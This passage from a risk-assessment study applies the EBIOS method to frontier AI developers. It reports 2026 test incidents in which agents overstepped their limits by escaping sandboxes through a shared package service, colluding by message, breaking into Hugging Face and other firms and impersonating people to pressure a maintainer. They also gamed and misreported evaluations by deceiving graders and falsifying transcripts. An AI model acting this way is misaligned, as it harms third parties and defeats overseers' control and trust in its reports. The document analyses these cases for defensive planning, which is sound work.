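So far, all the risk sources in the study have been people. EBIOS builds its scenarios around someone with an objective and leaves accidents to the security baseline. In the summer of 2026, several developers and a British government institute disclosed cases that fit neither category. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, attacked the systems of outside organisations during tests. No human attacker had sent them, but they worked around one obstacle after another, and a baseline written for accidents such as disk failures, power cuts and lost backups has no rule for that behaviour.

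### The incidents of 2026

All the cases happened in cybersecurity tests, for which the testers had switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The largest case began on 8 July, during a test called ExploitGym that measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that the agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. They could install software packages from Artifactory, an internal service that OpenAI ran using software from the company JFrog. Agents used this service to leave each other messages and then to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and has OpenAI as a customer. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets there, and obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

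Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming OpenAI. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected the two events the next day. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. Most of the activity came from a research model that only a small number of employees used, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

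OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour over six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text for three people to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. They describe these agents as often unreliable.

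OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes break-ins at three organisations in six runs, the earliest in April. The outside evaluator Irregular had supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models behaved differently:

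- Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data at a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it continued.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. It had considered that the internet might be real, but concluded that it was still in a simulation.
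- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after finding evidence that the company was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The OpenAI case is separate from the one at Hugging Face. According to EDRM (2026), Meta confirmed that its evaluator had misconfigured a test of its Muse Spark model. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that unintended internet access led some models to take offensive action in the real world, and says the company has fixed this. The Record reports that Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*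 notes that Google is also listed as an Irregular customer, but this is not evidence that a Google model did the same.

The open connection at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst incident, an agent submitted a malicious change to a piece of open-source software, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but thinks harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. AISI is itself an outside evaluator, with privileged access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

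Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12, but the two reviews counted different things under different conditions. Some of AISI's later agents also reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so its runs weren't independent. Both organisations were arranging for METR to review their cases.

### Gaps in the study

EBIOS scores a supplier as a possible route into the organisation. In the tests with Irregular, models got out through the supplier's environment and harmed third parties that would not appear on the developer's stakeholder map. A team can close this gap by also recording, in each supplier's entry, what the developer's models could reach through that supplier.

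The feared event proposed earlier for a model's intended behaviour also needs rewording, because it concerns a model in service and none of these models was serving customers when it attacked someone. "A running copy of any of our models attacks a third party" would cover these cases.

The Hugging Face case affected another business value, the trustworthiness of test results. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI, by contrast, says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts may describe different records, but a developer that relies on transcripts to approve a release needs to know which records an agent can change.

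Once the team has defined the feared event, it has to decide what to enter as the source. It could treat the model as an insider, a hazard or a separate category. The team can compare these options using the records from before 8 July, because OpenAI has since published much of what its staff could have known at the time.

### The model as an insider

The simplest solution is to add the model to the list of attackers in workshop 2. The European Commission's Code and the SL5 draft already count models as possible insiders, although the draft has no specific measures for misaligned models yet.

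In the Hugging Face case, the risk source would be "research model under test" and the target objective "pass a task that it can't solve in the intended way". Training rewards a model for passing, so motivation might get three plus signs. Resources might get two, for the model's technical skill and its access to internal services. That total of five would make the pair highly relevant.

OpenAI also had evidence of activity. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to get around the network block because its spreadsheet task depended on files it couldn't open. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and around that time an internal team noticed the disallowed access and the messages between agents. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory.

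In workshop 3, the team would have asked which outside party could help the model reach its objective. The records also showed that on 13 May an agent searched Hugging Face for a missing file it needed, using an access token that one of the platform's users had left exposed. A team with this pair on its list could therefore have identified the route and the eventual victim almost two months before the attack.

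It could also have gone wrong by copying the rest of the insider profile. A team thinking of the usual human motives for betrayal would probably have guarded the weights, and might also have assumed that insiders act alone or in very small groups. But hundreds of agents at OpenAI joined the attack, even though many of their transcripts show that they recognised it was outside their task.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, takes the insider view further in *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026). The map traces ways people could lose control of a model that automates a company's own AI research, for example if the model passed on its misalignment to its successors. It assumes that the model is highly capable, misaligned and prone to "scheming", meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't share.

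These assumptions are useful for planning against the worst case, but a developer shouldn't require evidence of scheming before it lists a model as a source of risk, because, as Apollo Research explains, a scheming model would hide its intentions and so be hard to identify. The Hugging Face agents might not have met that requirement. They tried to deceive the automated graders, but they described these attempts openly in their written reasoning, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to evade human reviewers.

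### The model as a hazard

Safety engineers often analyse how equipment could cause harm without attributing intent to it. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) distinguish risk modelling, which traces any path from a hazard to a harm, from threat modelling, which usually assumes an adversary who intends the harm. They adapt several engineering techniques to AI, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Koessler and Schuett had also reviewed.

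An STPA team begins with the losses it wants to prevent. It then draws the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller gets. For each control action, the team asks whether it would be unsafe for the controller to fail to take it, take it in the wrong circumstances, take it too early or too late, or end it too soon. Finally, the team works out how each unsafe case could happen.

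In Touzet and colleagues' example, an automated filter and a human policy team control what a language model may answer. The unsafe control action occurs when the filter approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol while the human override is delayed. A malicious user exploits this failure, but the analysis starts from the filter and would work equally well without a malicious user.

Applied to the Hugging Face case, the analysis could include these rows:

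| Controller | Control action | Why it was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Rewarding a result | The reward also went to some results that agents had obtained by unintended means |
| Test designers | Setting a task | No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
| Infrastructure engineers | Providing a package service | Agents that were meant to be isolated all used the same service |
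| On-call responders | Stopping a run | On 27 June they investigated an alert and advised that the run could continue |
| Staff who approve tests | Resuming tests | Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders of incident response understood the agents' messages |

A team could have found the first three problems from the design of the training and tests, before any agent misbehaved. It would not have predicted the unknown flaws in Artifactory, but it wouldn't have needed to, because STPA also covers what happens if a boundary fails. The last two rows point to missing feedback. One internal team had seen the message board in May, yet the people responsible for incident response didn't grasp its significance in early July. An STPA diagram would have had to show how that observation was supposed to reach them.

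The table was compiled with hindsight. An analysis done in April might have listed a hundred unsafe actions, with these five scattered among them. STPA doesn't estimate which actions are most likely, so a busy team could have read the whole list and started with others. The insider approach would have produced fewer entries and a rating for each, but it might have missed the faulty tasks, because focusing on an attacker's motives tends to draw attention away from the people who design the test.

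### A separate category for tendencies

The European Commission's Code lists propensities separately from capabilities. An EBIOS team could do the same by keeping a register of each model's tendencies, the conditions that bring them out and how often they occur. The team could start with the list in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which includes getting around shutdown mechanisms to continue a task and changing behaviour when the model detects a test. The list comes with five warning levels. At level 0, nobody has observed any indicator of loss of control, even in research, so the May events might already have taken OpenAI above it.

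The register could have included findings like those in OpenAI's retrospective analysis. Over part of a training run for the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often. Unauthorised communication between agents remained about as frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. In the ExploitGym test, agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more computation for reasoning. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

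OpenAI carried out this analysis after the attack. If it had tracked the same rates during training, it could have flagged the research model as unusually risky before giving it a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. But the register would not have included Hugging Face or Artifactory, and the team would still have needed a scenario to identify them.

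OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. AISI's case weakens this explanation. It happened about two weeks later in another organisation, and involved hard tasks, a persistent agent and messages offering to collaborate with other agents. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

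A model's tendencies also depend heavily on how people set it up. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its commercial products could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. A rate measured in one setting may therefore be badly wrong in another. The register should record the setting beside each rate, as the EBIOS team records a reason beside each attacker rating.

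Because tendencies are so difficult to measure, Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends starting with three things the organisation can decide for itself: the deployment context, the affordances (what the model is able to do) and the permissions (what it is allowed to do). For each affordance, the organisation asks whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible. Many of OpenAI's tests required package installation, but if someone had asked what else a shared package service made possible, they might have thought of messages between agents.

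The *Playbook* also divides loss of control by severity and by how hard the harm is to stop. "Deviation" covers harm below the level of a national emergency, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. The incidents of 2026 would all count as deviations. An assessment team should distinguish these levels, because its severity ratings would be useless if it treated every broken test as a step towards extinction, and it would have no way to rate a worse event if it treated them all as minor.

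An EBIOS study would probably work best by combining the approaches. The team opens a scenario because of a tendency in the register, instead of an attacker's motivation. It then uses STPA to find the routes and failed controls for workshops 3 and 4, and takes the severity from the reworded feared event. This requires no change to the method, because the 2024 edition lets a team add unintentional risks directly to the final grid. The team does need a named person to keep the register, since the warning signs at OpenAI were spread across training runs, tests and alerts that different people handled.

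### Models in use before release

The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for public release, so a safety process that starts when a company prepares a release would not have covered it.

Even when a company releases a model to the public, it has usually used the model internally first. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that these internal systems may be far more capable than anything on sale, particularly in cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI research. In a summary of a later report, Maheshwari and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which staff could use for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

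*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for telling authorities about the risks of internal use. Its single format is meant to satisfy California's law on frontier AI (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code. Each developer's report would cover two threats, autonomous misbehaviour by the model and human insiders, and examine the means, motive and opportunity for each.

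These headings would fit an EBIOS study well. Means and motive correspond to an attacker's resources and motivation, and opportunity covers the access and permissions that the team examines in workshops 3 and 4. For OpenAI's research model, means would have included strong hacking skills, motive would have included rewards for passing tests by any route, and opportunity would have included the shared package service. Listing the model alongside human insiders also makes it harder for a company that vets its engineers carefully to give its agents standing credentials.

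But a report can contain only what the company has noticed. If OpenAI had filed one on 6 July, its incident leaders could have described the attack on Artifactory but probably not the importance of the agents' messages. The reporting deadline matters too, because the agents took three days to go from posting the first messages on the new board to attacking Hugging Face. Regular reports could reveal a pattern that had been developing since May, but they would be too slow to stop an attack.

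The assessment team should therefore treat a new model's first internal use, like its release, as a reason to update the study. AISI learned a similar lesson about its own tests. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### Does a model have objectives?

Saying that a model had an objective, or wanted to pass a test, seems to credit it with a mind and could mislead the assessment. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic likewise found no sign in its cases that a model had pursued a goal of its own. It thought the models did what the test asked, mostly under the false impression that their targets were part of an exercise.

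The security specialist Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The name suits a system that fulfils a request in a way the requester would have rejected. A system can do this without having any goal beyond the request.

EBIOS uses objectives to predict which paths an attacker will take, and this doesn't require a theory of mind. A chess player can foresee many of a program's moves by assuming that it is trying to win, whatever she believes about its inner life. Similarly, a team needs only a reliable pattern of behavior, such as agents looking for another way to get a passing result when a task is unsolvable.

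This reply works only if the team has the pattern right, and OpenAI and METR describe the same attack differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. A team that accepted OpenAI's description would protect the places that store answers, while one that accepted METR's would also protect the scoring software and everything that documents it. Some of the agents' effort was also based on a mistake. They could already produce the "flags", the data that prove a task is complete, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check.

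The choice of words can also affect who takes responsibility. A developer that blames a model's objectives may overlook the open connection that its evaluator should have closed. Calling the event a malfunction, on the other hand, can draw attention away from the model's behaviour. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, has an AI-generated label that attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. That explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company, but not why it carried on in all four runs after recognising that the company was real.

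An assessment team can avoid much of this dispute by recording conditions and behaviour. An entry for OpenAI in early July might have read: "When agents can't solve a task and share a service, some use the service to get out of the test environment. This was observed in May and June." The team could check that entry against the next test, or decide not to give the agents a shared service in that test, without settling what the agents wanted.

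## How can likelihood be estimated when there are few past cases?

The public record of frontier model weight thefts is too short to show how often they happen, so an EBIOS team assigns each risk one of four likelihood levels and plots likelihood against severity on a grid. This is quick, but the grid can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

In an example with invented numbers, a team defines V2 as a 3% to 20% chance within a year and V3 as a 20% to 60% chance. It then rates two risks for harm to society, where severity level 3 covers damage of $100 million to $1 billion.

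| Risk | Chance in a year | Damage | Place on the grid | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with stolen user data | 21% | $110 million | V3, severity 3 | $23 million |
| Hidden flaw in a model that companies rely on | 19% | $900 million | V2, severity 3 | $171 million |

The extortion ranks higher because it has the same severity and a higher likelihood level, but its expected loss (the chance multiplied by the damage) is less than a seventh of the other's. Recolouring the cells wouldn't help, because V3 should be rated at least as bad as V2 in any sensible grid.

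The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described this failure in 2008 in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* He also showed that a grid can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random if severe events tend to be rare and frequent ones mild. A frontier developer's risks probably follow that pattern, since phishing emails arrive every day and model weights are seldom or never stolen.

Defenders of grids usually say they are for discussion and setting priorities. A grid gives managers and engineers one short list to argue about, and the vaccine firm didn't need a precise percentage to see that its IT provider was the most urgent problem. Expected loss is also an incomplete guide, because a company might survive ten losses of $20 million in different years but not a single loss of $200 million. This defence is convincing when the risks are far apart on the grid, but weaker when they are close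 together or when management wants to know whether a measure is worth its cost. A team can at least write its estimated chance and loss beside each entry, which would have exposed the error in the table.

### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI, describes a way to calculate such numbers. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. There is little else to compare this work with. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) model AI help with data-destroying worms and point out that few published risk models explain how AI cyber capabilities might cause harm.

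The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. SaferAI sorts attackers by RAND's categories, OC1 to OC5. Its example lists allow 560 combinations. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, the researchers cut these to nine, keeping attacks that were realistic, common in the past and likely to become easier with AI. The nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, to show whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended targets.

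In the second step, the researchers split each risk into four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

In a hypothetical example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 30 attempts, 8% and $250,000, the total rises to $72 million. That is 3.6 times as much, although no single factor has grown by more than 60%.

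The researchers then break the chance of success into attack steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It lists 14 "tactics", such as getting initial access or moving from one machine to another. A tactic goes into the risk model only if failing at it would end the attack. Some tactics can involve several techniques. If two independent techniques work 30% and 40% of the time, an attacker who needs both to work succeeds 12% of the time. An attacker who needs only one to work and can try both succeeds 58% of the time. An attacker who can try only one, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the victim, succeeds at most 40% of the time.

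The third step is a baseline, an estimate of every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. The researchers used police and government data, security companies' reports and case studies, and an expert reviewed each baseline. These are their estimates for three steps of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm:

| Step | Low (5%) | Best guess | High (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
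| Running code on the victim's machines | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Collecting the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |

If the best guess for each step is right, an attacker gets through all three about 32% of the time. The figure is 4% if all three estimates are at the low end and 77% if they are all at the high end, even though this is a common crime with years of data.

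Murray and colleagues tested the review by secretly changing the three best guesses to 85%, 90% and 25% and rewriting the reasons to match. The reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert, and the researchers had warned him that some values might be false.

The fourth step links the factors to AI test scores. From more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks, the researchers chose Cybench, which has 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities from companies' bug bounty programmes. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, such as talking an employee into revealing a password, so estimates for those steps are extrapolated.

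In the fifth step, experts estimate what a given score would mean for an attack. They typically estimate how likely a criminal group is to succeed at a step of the attack if it has full access to an AI model that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts give a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth is within the range. They answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer again without having to agree.

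The ransomware scenario required about 50 such estimates from each expert. SaferAI invited 43 people and nine took part. The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's post on the forum LessWrong. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

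The sixth step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A program turns each expert's range into a probability distribution. It then repeatedly draws a value for every factor and calculates the harm. In each round it takes all the values from the same expert, so that one person's optimism about several factors isn't averaged away.

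For quantities without a natural maximum, such as the number of attackers, the method calculates the mean as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6, where *a* and *b* are the bounds of the distribution and *m* is the best guess. With bounds of 50 and 600 and a best guess of 100, the mean is 175. A small chance of a very high value can therefore raise the estimated risk well above the level an expert considers most likely.

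### What the nine risk models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. It rose significantly again with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases, and AI didn't consistently help skilled attackers more or less than unskilled ones.

The figure of seven out of nine is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because SaferAI selected scenarios in which it expected AI to help. The result for "current" AI is also about a year old, and AI models have improved greatly since then.

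The findings about which steps hinder attackers most may be more useful. In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI find it harder to gain administrator rights than to move between machines. With late-2025 AI, moving between machines is the harder step. A defender who relied on the older ranking might therefore strengthen defenses against the wrong step.

The uncertainty is large and grows with the AI's assumed ability. In the companion report, Murray and colleagues found that the human experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Their combined estimate of total harm was so skewed that its average was above the 75th percentile. A few very bad outcomes therefore account for much of the expected loss.

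Some experts may also have misjudged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from the others' should normally give a wider range. The researchers measured how well each expert did this as a correlation, where 1 would be perfect. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

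The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. The other eight scenarios have only simulated estimates, so their results may be systematically too low. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

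### From many victims to one developer

These risk models estimate the harm that attackers do to other people with the help of AI. To estimate an attack on the developer itself, a team has to change most of the inputs:

| Factor in SaferAI's risk models | What the developer's team needs |
|---|---|
| All attackers of a certain type | Groups with a reason to attack this company, from workshop 2 |
| Attempts against all victims | Serious attempts on the company and its suppliers, from their logs |
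| Average success against a type of victim | Success against this company's defences, from tests in which specialists play the attacker |
| Damage in dollars | Separate estimates of harm to the company and to society |

For stolen weights, the team should estimate the chance of at least one successful theft, rather than scale harm with the number of successful attacks as SaferAI's formula does. The first theft does most of the harm because the thief can make further copies. If three intelligence services each make two serious attempts a year, and each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%.

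An attack through a supplier needs extra steps. If a spy has a 10% chance of breaking into a data centre operator and then a 20% chance of getting from there to the model weights, that route has a 2% chance of success. The team needs the supplier's help to estimate the first probability, and the supplier may prefer not to reveal it.

A clean record provides only limited reassurance. Suppose ten developers had each operated for three years without a theft, which makes 30 company-years. If the true risk were 9.5% per company-year, and the years were independent, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no theft. The record would make a risk of 30% a year very unlikely, but it wouldn't be enough to distinguish 1% from 5% with any confidence. It would also leave out any thefts that nobody noticed.

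### When failures coincide

All of these calculations depend on whether failures are independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that to copy the weights a thief must get past both the login system and the monitoring that stops large transfers. Each control has a 5% chance of failing under attack. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or 1 in 400.

Now suppose the same supplier provides the software for both. The thief has a 3% chance of compromising the supplier, which would disable both controls at once. For each control still to fail 5% of the time overall, it must fail on its own about 2.1% of the time when the supplier is intact. The chance that both fail is then:

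0.03 + 0.97 × 0.021² ≈ 3.04%

This is 12 times the first answer, even though neither control has become less reliable. A third control from the same supplier would appear to reduce the risk to 1 in 8,000, but the real figure would stay at about 3% because a compromised supplier would disable that control too. The developer would do better to buy one of the controls from a different supplier.

Assuming that controls fail independently can also overstate the risk, when an attacker needs only one of them to fail. If the thief needs to defeat only one of the two controls, the assumption gives a 9.75% chance of success, but with the shared supplier the chance is about 7%. Because the same assumption understates the risk when an attacker needs several failures at once, a team can't correct for dependence by adding a fixed margin to every estimate.

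SaferAI's method partly addresses the problem by estimating the chance of each step given that the previous one has succeeded. It can also treat a shared cause, such as the supplier in the example, as a separate event that affects several others. When the cause is unknown, a mathematical function called a copula can make two factors rise and fall together. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of the cyber risk models for simplicity. Those models also don't account for the fact that more criminals will probably attempt an attack as it becomes more likely to work.

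Adding every dependence to a risk model would take a lot of work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the number of pairs that might be related grows from ten with five factors to 45 with ten factors. Experts would have to estimate how strongly the factors in each pair are related, and bad guesses could do more harm than leaving the connections out. A developer can start with the suppliers it already knows are shared and ask which controls would fail if each supplier failed.

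### Trees, bands and unforeseen scenarios

SaferAI's approach is a form of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power and spaceflight. The first large application of this method was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400. Critics attacked the study's figures, and the US nuclear regulator partially rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had identified seemingly minor events as major contributors to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that year developed from such events. The study also listed its assumptions, so later analysts could dispute them individually.

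The study used two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards, which helps a team find causes it has missed. For stolen weights, the tree might first divide into theft from the developer and theft from another custodian, and each branch would divide again into the failures it requires. An event tree starts from a first event, such as the theft of an administrator's password, and works forwards to show how much each later defence matters. One branch follows what happens if monitoring detects the login, and the other what happens if it doesn't.

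Both work best when engineers can list the parts of a system and how often each one fails. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that neural networks don't divide into parts like this, and that an AI system may fail in ways nobody has included in a diagram. A tree can therefore describe the data centre and the people around a model much better than the model itself.

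Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method by using broad bands for likelihood and severity, roughly a factor of ten wide, because precise probabilities would imply more knowledge than anyone has. They also have assessors go systematically through the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it can affect, and the parts of society it could harm, rather than start from well-known attacks. The assessors trace paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and record the evidence and assumptions for each estimate.

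This should find scenarios that SaferAI's selection would miss, because SaferAI favours attacks that have happened before. It may also find too many, and Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming. The bands also have some of the same problems as grids. If each band spans a factor of ten, two risks with the same pair of bands can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss.

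A proposal called "dark speculation" addresses unforeseen scenarios by having one group write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Separating the tasks is sensible because people who have to quantify a scenario may avoid inventing ones that are hard to quantify. But the underwriters would have no past claims to work from, so their figures would be expert judgements like SaferAI's.

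Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also use Bayesian networks, but to decide whether a threat has crossed a threshold. Their networks represent the attackers, defences and AI capabilities that together determine this, rather than following one attack step by step. The number of probabilities needed can grow quickly. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions in principle needs a separate probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other.

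### Is a direct estimate better?

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubted that multiplying experts' estimates of many small steps would work better than describing the AI model to the experts and asking them for the median yearly damage. Experts asked directly could allow for things the step-by-step estimate leaves out. For example, more people might attack if an attack proved very profitable, and victims might spend more on defence after the first losses. The commenter thought that missing one such consideration could matter more than all the precision gained on individual steps.

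SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which detailed questions produced better estimates than a single broad one. Dividing a risk into a chain of steps also shows where it comes from, so a defender can see which step to strengthen. But SaferAI wasn't sure whether better estimates for each step would still give a better overall estimate once combined.

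The commenter also argued that a chain can hide disagreement. If experts agree about every step but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organiser has already decided that for them. SaferAI answered that experts who disagree about a total may be imagining different attacks. It would like to run both kinds of exercise and use the direct estimates to check the chain, but hasn't yet had the time or money.

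Neither side has tested its view on AI risks. A direct estimate takes a developer little extra effort, because the experts are already gathered. The team could ask them for the total first, so that the chain doesn't influence their answer, and then compare the two estimates. If the direct estimate is 10% and the chain gives 0.5%, the team should look for a missing route or a shared supplier before using either number.

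### Problems the workshop left open

Validation is the most basic difficulty that Jackson and colleagues report from the workshop. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but the catastrophes these risk models cover haven't happened. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources disagree about the damage and rarely record whether AI contributed to it. Researchers can still test parts of a risk model. For example, they can give novice hackers access to an AI model, measure how much better they do, and compare the result with the experts' predictions.

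Any set of scenarios is incomplete, so adding up their risks probably gives a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that the total is too high, but not that it is acceptable. For example, a developer whose listed scenarios add up to a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe can't conclude that it has met a 2% limit.

Jackson and colleagues warn that dividing a risk model more finely can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. They suggest varying each input to see whether the result changes. If halving the estimated number of attackers barely affects the result, the team can leave that estimate as it is and study an input that matters more.

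Simulated experts raise a problem because they are language models, the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A model's estimates reflect its training data, and a more capable model might bias its estimates without anyone noticing. Jackson and colleagues don't rule the practice out, because human experts are scarce, but they want human oversight and much more testing.

Workshop participants largely agreed that the field should use several risk models and compare them. Two models may give different estimates of yearly damage but still show that the same measure would reduce it most. If one model gives a 2% chance that weights are stolen and another gives 10%, but both show the largest improvement from removing a shared supplier, the developer has a good reason to replace that supplier. The developer still doesn't know whether the remaining risk is low enough to accept.

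## What does a full assessment of one developer look like?

No EBIOS study of a frontier AI developer seems to be public. The joint analysis that ANSSI issued for the Paris summit describes the main attack scenarios without rating them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) takes the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the EU Code, but it is a template for a company's policy, with placeholders to fill in, not a finished assessment. The example below therefore uses an invented company, Larkfield, with illustrative facts and ratings.

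Larkfield has 600 staff and sells access to one general-purpose model. It is training a successor, which early tests place above the company's capability threshold for cyberattacks. It depends on three partners:

- A cloud provider rents it the clusters for training and also serves its model to customers.
- A data contractor supplies examples written by experts for post-training.
- An evaluator tests how well the successor can hack, using an access key that works without the usual filters. It plans 2,000 test runs over the next year.

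### Workshops 1 and 2: values, gaps and attackers

The team keeps four business values and rates each feared event on the separate scales for company and society.

| Business value | Feared event | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An outsider holds a complete copy of the successor | 3 | 5 |
| Integrity of training | The finished successor has a hidden behaviour | 4 | 5 |
| Intended behaviour | An outsider uses the successor without its filters for several hours | 2 | 3 |
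| Service to users | All users lose access for more than a day | 2 | 2 |

The third event gets only a 3 for society because Larkfield can cancel the key.

For the security baseline, the team adds the self-assessment questions in ANSSI's joint analysis to the usual standards. Larkfield's answers to three questions are unsatisfactory. The first is whether vendors, including data providers, meet cybersecurity standards, and Larkfield's contract with the data contractor doesn't mention any. The second is whether the customer could in practice leave a provider in the time available. Larkfield has the contractual right to leave its cloud provider, but moving would take 11 weeks. The third is who has access to the system in each phase of its life, and Larkfield's list omits the evaluator's staff. These gaps are small enough for the study to continue.

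In workshop 2, the team selects three pairs of risk source and objective. It rates them only on motivation and resources because it has little evidence of recent activity.

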